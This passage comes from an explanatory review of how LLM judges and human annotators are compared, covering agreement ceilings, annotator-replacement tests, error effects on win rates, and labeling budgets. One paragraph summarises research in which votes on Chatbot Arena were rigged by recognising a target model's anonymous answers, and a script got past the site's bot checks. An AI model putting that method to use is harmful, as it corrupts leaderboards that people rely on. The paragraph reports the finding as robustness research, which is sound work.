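A fairer test would set one annotator aside, find the items on which all the others agree, and compare how often the judge and the set-aside annotator match them. If the annotator matches the others 90% of the time and the judge 78%, the judge is missing something that people see. Even this test would need many more labels, because one MT-Bench pair contributes only 11 items and another 14.

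When people differ in taste, Elangovan and colleagues suggest comparing whole distributions of labels. They group items by the most common human label and check whether the judge's labels in each group divide among the options in the same proportions as people's. A judge that reproduces a 60–40 split then does better than one that always picks the more popular option. The method can hide rare but serious mistakes on individual items, so they recommend using it alongside the ordinary figures.

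### When the judge influences the human labels

Comparing a judge with people is circular if the judge helped produce or select the human labels. AlpacaFarm did this on a small scale when it dropped the annotator who matched GPT-4 only about half the time. A stricter rule could do more harm. For example, half the annotators might agree with GPT-4 80% of the time and the other half, who have different tastes, 60% of the time. Dropping the second half would raise GPT-4's agreement with people from 70% to 80% without improving GPT-4.

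MT-Bench may have a larger problem. When its annotators disagreed with GPT-4, they saw its reasoning, and in 34% of these cases they wanted to change their vote. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the published agreement figures use the original or the changed votes.

If the 85% includes changed votes, and everyone who changed moved to GPT-4's choice, the original agreement with GPT-4 would have been about 77%. Agreement between people would probably have been lower too, since GPT-4's reasoning moved them toward the same choices. If the 85% uses the original votes, it doesn't need this correction, but GPT-4 may still have influenced it, because annotators who had read GPT-4's objections to their early choices may have adopted its standards for later ones.

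Results from Chatbot Arena suggest that this procedure was not the only reason for the high agreement. Arena's visitors voted without seeing GPT-4's opinion, and in a sample of past votes GPT-4 agreed with them 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. These items had different prompts and a wider range of models, and each had only one vote, so there is no figure for agreement between humans to compare with the 87%.

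A judge may also have seen the human labels during training. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) warn in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that MT-Bench and other popular collections are public and could be in the training data of the models that researchers test on them. A model that had memorized the votes could exceed the 89% ceiling. New labels for new answers avoid this, as long as the annotators don't consult a chatbot.

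### The alternative annotator test

An agreement figure doesn't tell researchers whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators, who should each label the same 50 to 100 items, and it works like this:

1. Set one annotator aside, for example Ada.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators the judge matches and how many Ada matches. Whichever of them matches more people wins the item. If they match equally many, both get credit for it.
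3. Work out the share of items credited to the judge and the share credited to Ada, then subtract an allowance from Ada's share because human labels cost more.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the judge's share is clearly higher than Ada's reduced share.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance is 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts, 15 when they are skilled workers and 10 when they are crowdworkers. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. If it beats an expert on 30% of items, loses on 40% and draws on the rest, it is ten points behind, but with enough items it will still win that comparison under the test's rules.

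Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten labelled datasets. To pass, a model had to beat at least half of the human annotators, and at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. The version of MT-Bench in this experiment had 120 items, three annotators and about two labels per item. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the majority label 68% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 66% of the time, but it didn't beat any of the three annotators. In a later trial with random subsets and step-by-step reasoning, it beat 40% of the annotators on average, which was still too few to pass.

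This contradicts the 2023 result less than it seems to. A failed test can mean that the judge is worse than people or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. When an item has two labels, setting one annotator aside leaves a single person to compare with, and that person may hold the minority view. Calderon and colleagues say that a judge is less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot.

They also proved that the ideal judge under this test always predicts the majority label. This is reasonable for factual items if the majority is usually right, but on matters of taste the test rewards a judge for ignoring the minority.

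### A version for crowdsourced labels

Crowdworkers often label only a few items each, so no group of annotators has labeled the whole set. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to this situation. They draw three human labels for each item in a random sample, then replace one with the judge's label. If the judge reflects what people have in common, agreement among the three labels should fall very little, or even rise.

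The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and repeats the procedure 300 times with different samples. By default, it allows the judge to increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within that limit in about 95% of the samples.

In simulations with 200 items and known right answers, the test accepted 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The results were similar on real data from CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with known contents, which people identify correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

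The test becomes uninformative when people hardly agree. A simulated judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, because replacing one random label with another changes nothing. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, including images, video and speech, were below that level.

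A judge can also pass the test while ignoring a minority view. When the simulated annotators were split into a larger and a smaller group with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately if researchers want to preserve differences of opinion. They also offer a stricter version of the test that fails a judge for raising agreement too much. Neither version can detect a mistake that the judge and the human annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone.

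### Above human agreement in one study, below it in another

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models as judges on 20 collections of labels. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection. Using each model's best prompt raised this to 95, a little under half.

On MultiPref, one of the 20 collections, panels of three people had an alpha of 0.28. Alpha rose to 0.33 when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one person, but fell to 0.24 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and to 0.12 with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

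These changes understate the differences between the judges because one of the three pairs in each mixed panel is still two people. Without that pair, alpha is roughly 0.36 between Gemini and a person and 0.22 between GPT-5.6 Terra and a person, compared with 0.28 between people. All the judges were tested on the same items and against the same human labels, so the gap reflects the models and how they responded to the prompt.

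How well a model can stand in for people depends as much on the subject as on the model. On a collection about loneliness, people agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.90, but the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. On one about persuasion, human alpha was 0.31 and no mixed panel exceeded 0.18. A model that does well on chatbot preferences may therefore be a poor substitute for people on another task, whether or not people tend to agree on that task.

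Shoaeinaeini and colleagues used LLM judges to compare booking dialogues. When a judge and an annotator both picked a winner, they agreed 76.3% of the time, much more often than two annotators did (65.1%). If two annotators agree 65.1% of the time, a judge can agree with an annotator at most 77% of the time, so the judges seem to have picked the more popular answer almost every time.

That result is uncertain because the human figure comes from only 109 pairs of dialogues and has a standard error of nearly five points. If the true agreement were 70%, the ceiling could be as high as 82%. The published counts also show some clear mistakes by the judges. Of the 71 pairs on which both annotators chose the same winner, each judge picked the other dialogue in seven or eight, about one in ten.

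With ties counted, the judges agreed with people 59.0% of the time, and the ceiling on agreement could be anywhere from 47% to 64%. One judge called a tie on 0.6% of pairs and the other on 7.4%, compared with 22% of human ratings. A judge that called more ties might have scored higher, but only if it called them on the same pairs as people.

Agreement with human annotators also means less here than in an ordinary chatbot comparison, because both the annotators and the judges were guessing which system a simulated customer would prefer. The judges may be very good at predicting the annotators' guesses without being good at predicting what real customers want.

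### Borrowing the human figure from another study

A researcher who has only one human label per item can be misled by using MT-Bench's 81% as the standard for a new judge. The booking study's judges fell five points short of that figure but were 11 points ahead of the study's own annotators.

| Study, ties removed | Two people agree | Possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, booking dialogues | 65% | 65% to 77% |
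| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench first turn | 81% | 81% to 89% |
| Itzhak and colleagues, selected coding prompts | 94% | 94% to 97% |

An LLM judge that agreed with people 76% of the time would score close to the maximum possible in the first study, but at least 18 percentage points below the maximum in the third.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Even a good judge will therefore probably agree with people less often in a study of two leading chatbots.

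Two LLM judges can agree with each other more often than either agrees with people, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human judgments. On MT-Bench's first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 chose the same winner 94% of the time, but each agreed with people only 85% of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* scored its caregiving dialogues with Claude Opus 4.7 and repeated the check with a judge from a different developer, DeepSeek. A second judge can expose preferences peculiar to one model, but not those both models share.

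It is better to collect a second label on a random sample of the study's own items. With 200 items and agreement of around 81%, the standard error is about three percentage points. Two labels per item give only a range for the highest agreement with human labels that a judge could reach. A third and fourth label on the same items would begin to show whether people are mildly divided on most of them or evenly split on a few, and so whether a judge that already matches human agreement could still do better.

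## How annotator error changes win rates, rankings and budgets

Labeling mistakes that favor neither chatbot only make the better one's lead look smaller, but mistakes that favor one of them can put the wrong chatbot first, however many labels researchers collect.

### Random errors shrink a lead

Suppose chatbot X would win a share *w* of labels if every annotator read carefully, but a share *e* of labels record the opposite choice, whichever chatbot that helps. X keeps the wins that annotators recorded correctly and gains the losses that they recorded wrongly:

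observed win rate = *w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e* = *w*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*

With a true win rate of 60% and an error rate of 20%, the observed win rate is 0.36 + 0.20 = 56%. The lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6.

A smaller lead takes more items to detect. The standard error of a win rate falls with the square root of the number of items, so a lead 0.6 times as large takes about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many items. The last column below gives the number of items, with one label each, needed for an 80% chance of detecting X's lead at the usual 5% significance level.

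| Labels in error | Observed win rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | about 190 |
| 10% | 58% | about 300 |
| 20% | 56% | about 540 |
| 30% | 54% | about 1,220 |
| 40% | 52% | about 4,900 |

Someone who clicks at random is right half the time, so an error rate of 20% could mean that 40% of the labels are guesses.

If the error rate is below 50% and the same for every chatbot, all the leads shrink by the same factor and the order stays the same. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues didn't flip any simulated labels when ranking chatbots in AlpacaFarm, although they flipped a quarter of them when training chatbots, to imitate human inconsistency.

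Unequal error rates can change how chatbots rank even if annotators have no bias toward either side of a comparison. Suppose researchers compare X and Y with the same reference chatbot, and annotators who made no errors would choose X 60% of the time and Y 58%. If X's answers contain many claims that take a long time to check, annotators might make errors on 30% of X's items and only 10% of Y's. X would then score 54% and Y 56.4%.

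### Biases that more labels don't remove

Suppose X should win 52% of items against Y, whose answers are always longer. If 10% of the labels are random clicks, X's observed win rate is 51.8%. If that 10% comes from people who pick the longer answer without reading, the rate falls to 46.8% and Y seems better. In the second case, a researcher with 100 labels would probably call it a draw, because the standard error is five points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the researcher would wrongly be confident that Y is better.

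AlpacaFarm's annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time. The language models that simulated them had similar preferences, at 64% and 63%. These figures don't measure bias alone, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Length alone wasn't enough to win. LLaMA 7B, which wasn't trained as a chatbot, wrote the longest answers in the study, averaging about 950 characters, but people preferred them to the reference chatbot's only 6.5% of the time.

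But answer length probably affected one surprising result. The project trained a small model on human preferences with a reinforcement learning method called PPO. This model won 55.1% of its human comparisons with the reference chatbot, while ChatGPT won 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and those answers averaged 333 characters, while the PPO model's averaged 620 to 680 around the stage of training where it did best. In a similar automatic test without the length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

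The longer answers could also contain more mistakes. Before preference training, the model answered a question about who made Berlin in one sentence, crediting the German people. After PPO training on human labels, its answer was a paragraph of history that called Otto von Bismarck, the German Empire's first chancellor, a mayor. The answer from the version trained on simulated labels included the claim that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear whether preference training made the answers more accurate.

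In one experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gave language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another marked errors in them, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for authoritative answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

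The quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the ratings. But in an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. A chatbot that gives a confident but made-up answer could therefore outrank one that declines to answer.

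Adding annotators with the same habits won't correct this error. Researchers have to change what annotators see or how they check it, for example by balancing answer lengths, as HREF did, or supplying a reference solution.

### Why rankings can agree when single labels don't

AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators were language models with different prompts. They matched the majority of three people on only 65% of items, yet the simulated and human rankings of chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

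Random errors can leave two raters with the same win rate even when they often disagree on individual items. Suppose a person and a judge each make the wrong choice on a random 20% of items, independently of each other. They agree on only 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²) because their mistakes mostly fall on different items. But if X should win 60% of comparisons, both give it a win rate of 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2).

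AlpacaFarm calculated win rates from 805 instructions, which gives a standard error of less than two points. The chatbots' human win rates varied much more than that, from 6.5% to 69.8%.

| Chatbot or training method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
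| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and LLaMA 7B were ready-made models, and the other six were versions of LLaMA 7B that the project trained in different ways. Almost any judge would rank GPT-4 first and the original LLaMA 7B last, which raises the correlation. Among the six versions the project trained, the correlation was 0.94, which for six models means that two adjacent models swapped places.

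Part of the human order is also uncertain. If we treat the win rates as independent, five of the nine gaps between adjacent win rates in the human column are smaller than two standard errors. A second group of annotators might well have produced a slightly different order, so a correlation of 0.98 with this order doesn't show that the simulated annotators can distinguish chatbots with similar win rates.

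A correlation between rankings also ignores the size of the win rates. People gave the PPO model a 55% win rate against the reference chatbot, but the simulated annotators gave it only 47%, which means they preferred the reference chatbot. The rank correlation can still be nearly perfect because the reference chatbot isn't one of the ranked systems.

For each method that learns from preferences, Dubois and colleagues trained two models, one on simulated labels for the simulated column and one on human labels for the human column. The 0.98 therefore shows that simulation can help researchers choose a training method, but not that training on simulated labels produces a chatbot people like. When people judged the PPO model trained on simulated labels, it won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the 44% without any preference training.

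Shared biases also raise the correlation. The simulated annotators favored long answers about as much as the human annotators did, so both would have ranked a long-winded chatbot higher.

### What poor votes do to a leaderboard

Close contests affect Arena's ranking more because it includes so many chatbots. In the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses, an unexpected result moves the scores more than an expected one. If a chatbot with a 95% chance of winning loses, the vote pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent would, in proportion to 0.95 and 0.50. A careless vote for the weaker chatbot therefore distorts the scores most when the two chatbots are very unequal.

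In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) tested how random votes affect the Arena ranking. They took about 55,000 published votes on 64 chatbots and treated them as correct. They then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones, to simulate visitors who didn't care, and recalculated the ranking.

| Chatbot | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
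|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, Mistral fell five places, Llama-2-13B rose five and Llama-2-7B did not move. Llama-2-13B had fallen two places with 5% random votes, so its rise looks like chance rather than a steady effect. Zhao and colleagues give only one rank for each setting, with no range over repeated random draws, so a five-place change is possible but may not be typical.

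The effect would be much milder under the shrinkage formula. If 10% of votes are random, 5% are wrong on average, and each lead shrinks by only a tenth. But if 64 chatbots had win rates spread evenly from 20% to 80%, neighboring chatbots would be less than one point apart. The three chatbots in the experiment together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, or fewer than 2,000 each on average, which gives a standard error of more than one point. Their exact ranks were therefore uncertain even without the random votes.

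Random votes can also change the rankings slightly because chatbots on Arena don't all face the same opponents. If 10% of votes are random, a 90% win rate falls to 86%, which reduces the estimated difference in Bradley–Terry scores by 17%, while a 55% win rate falls to 54.5%, which reduces the difference by only 10%. A chatbot's score therefore drops more if it came from easy wins than if it came from narrow wins over strong opponents.

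Deliberate votes for one chatbot had a larger and more consistent effect. With 10% of votes cast this way, Llama-2-7B rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral from 36th to 29th and Llama-2-13B from 39th to 28th. Arena hides the chatbots' names, but a developer can calculate how likely its own model was to write a given answer. Zhao and colleagues' program recognized 91% to 100% of the target model's answers and correctly rejected 87% to 90% of the others. They also used a script that got past the live site's bot checks and submitted 100 votes, all ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

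Disagreement with others is an unreliable sign that a voter is careless. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Although the students had clear criteria and unlimited time, their agreement was low, with Fleiss' kappas from −0.12 to 0.27. A filter based on agreement would have removed conscientious people along with careless ones. The researchers suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the chatbots instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which systems are better.

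A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even if nobody adds bad votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
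| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two decisive Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never matter, and the two versions were practically tied. The result is a good reason not to make much of first place, but it doesn't mean the whole ranking is arbitrary.

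MT-Bench's ranking may have been more stable simply because it had only six chatbots of very different ability. Huang and colleagues think the reason was its expert annotators and carefully designed questions, but they also found that the ranking is more fragile when scores are close. Basketball rankings are fragile too, even though game results don't depend on annotators' judgment.

Arena already had safeguards when Zhao and colleagues tested it, including bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and a check for users with unusual voting patterns. According to Huang and colleagues, another 2025 study proposed requiring users to log in, limiting how fast they can vote and detecting malicious votes more actively. Its authors included Chiang and other members of the team that built Arena. These measures make cheating harder but don't help much with an honest visitor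 who clicks without reading.

To address that problem, Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't reveal differences between chatbots, and sending specialist prompts to people who can judge them. Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, so chatbots can share a rank when the data don't show which is better. These ranks are a better guide than a strict order, although Huang and colleagues found cases where, even on this measure, removing a few votes meant a chatbot was no longer the sole leader.

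### What $1,000 buys

At AlpacaFarm's price of $0.30 per label, $1,000 buys one label on each of 3,333 items or three labels on each of 1,111. Suppose again that X's true win rate is 60% and each annotator makes random errors on 20% of items. The majority vote of three annotators is then wrong on 10.4% of items.

| | 3,333 items, one label | 1,111 items, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Expected win rate | 56.0% | 57.9% |
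| Standard error | 0.86 points | 1.48 points |
| Lead divided by standard error | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The majority labels are more accurate and give a win rate closer to the true one. But the single labels are better for detecting that X is ahead, because losing two thirds of the items outweighs the gain in accuracy. Labeling a new item tests the chatbots on another prompt, instead of only checking the annotator on an old one.

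In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two programs that answer yes or no. With a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of choosing correctly, as long as labels are better than guesses. They checked more than four billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception for smaller budgets. The rule can fail if labeling errors favor the worse program or if new items are expensive.

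Each new item in a chatbot study costs money before anyone labels it, because somebody has to write the prompt and generate the answers. In the example above, three labels per item become the better choice once that cost exceeds about 50 cents. A study with a fixed set of prompts, such as MT-Bench's 80 questions, soon runs out of new items.

The number of annotators also limits how precisely a study can estimate a win rate. If annotators' personal win rates for X vary with a standard deviation of five points, a team of 13, like AlpacaFarm's, leaves a standard error of 5/√13 = 1.4 points that adding items cannot reduce. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this problem using labels for toxic comments, where the same people had labeled batches of 20. They simulated a comparison between two models,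 one slightly worse than the other. When they ignored who had given each label, 500 labels seemed enough to separate the models on accuracy, but they needed 2,500 once they took the batches into account.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree* that the smallest adequate budget almost always involved more than 10 responses per item, especially for measures that compare the full spread of opinion. A win rate doesn't need to show how people divide on each item, so this finding isn't a reason to collect 10 labels per item for an ordinary ranking.

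Testing an LLM judge usually requires repeated labels, because researchers can't estimate the ceiling from single ones. Three labels on 1,111 items would measure human agreement with a standard error of about one point. But they wouldn't narrow the range for the ceiling any further than two labels do, because with two options and three labels, the share of unanimous items follows directly from the raw agreement. A fourth label adds information because it separates 3–1 from 2–2 votes.

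Researchers who buy three labels per item shouldn't automatically reduce them to a majority. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) proved in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that, on matters of taste, majority labels can rank two judges in the wrong order. Suppose people are unanimous on 100 items and split 70–30 on another 200. Judge A picks the popular answer on the unanimous items and the unpopular one on the rest, while Judge B does the reverse. Judge B matches the majority on 200 items and Judge A on only 100, but Judge A would agree with a randomly chosen person more often, on an average of 160 items compared with 140 for Judge B.

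| | Agrees with a random person | Agrees with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 53.3% | 47.7% |
| Judge B | 46.7% | 52.3% |

Judge B disagrees with every annotator on a third of the items but scores higher against the majority vote, because voting makes the 70–30 items look more one-sided than they are. Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with each annotator separately and averaging the results. If researchers can establish the correct answer to an item, they should use it instead of the labels.

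The same $1,000 can pay for both a ranking and a test of a judge. Three labels on each of 200 random items cost $180, and the remaining $820 buys single labels on another 2,733 items. The standard error of the win rate rises only from 0.86 to about 0.92 points, and researchers can also measure human agreement with a standard error of about 2.4 points.
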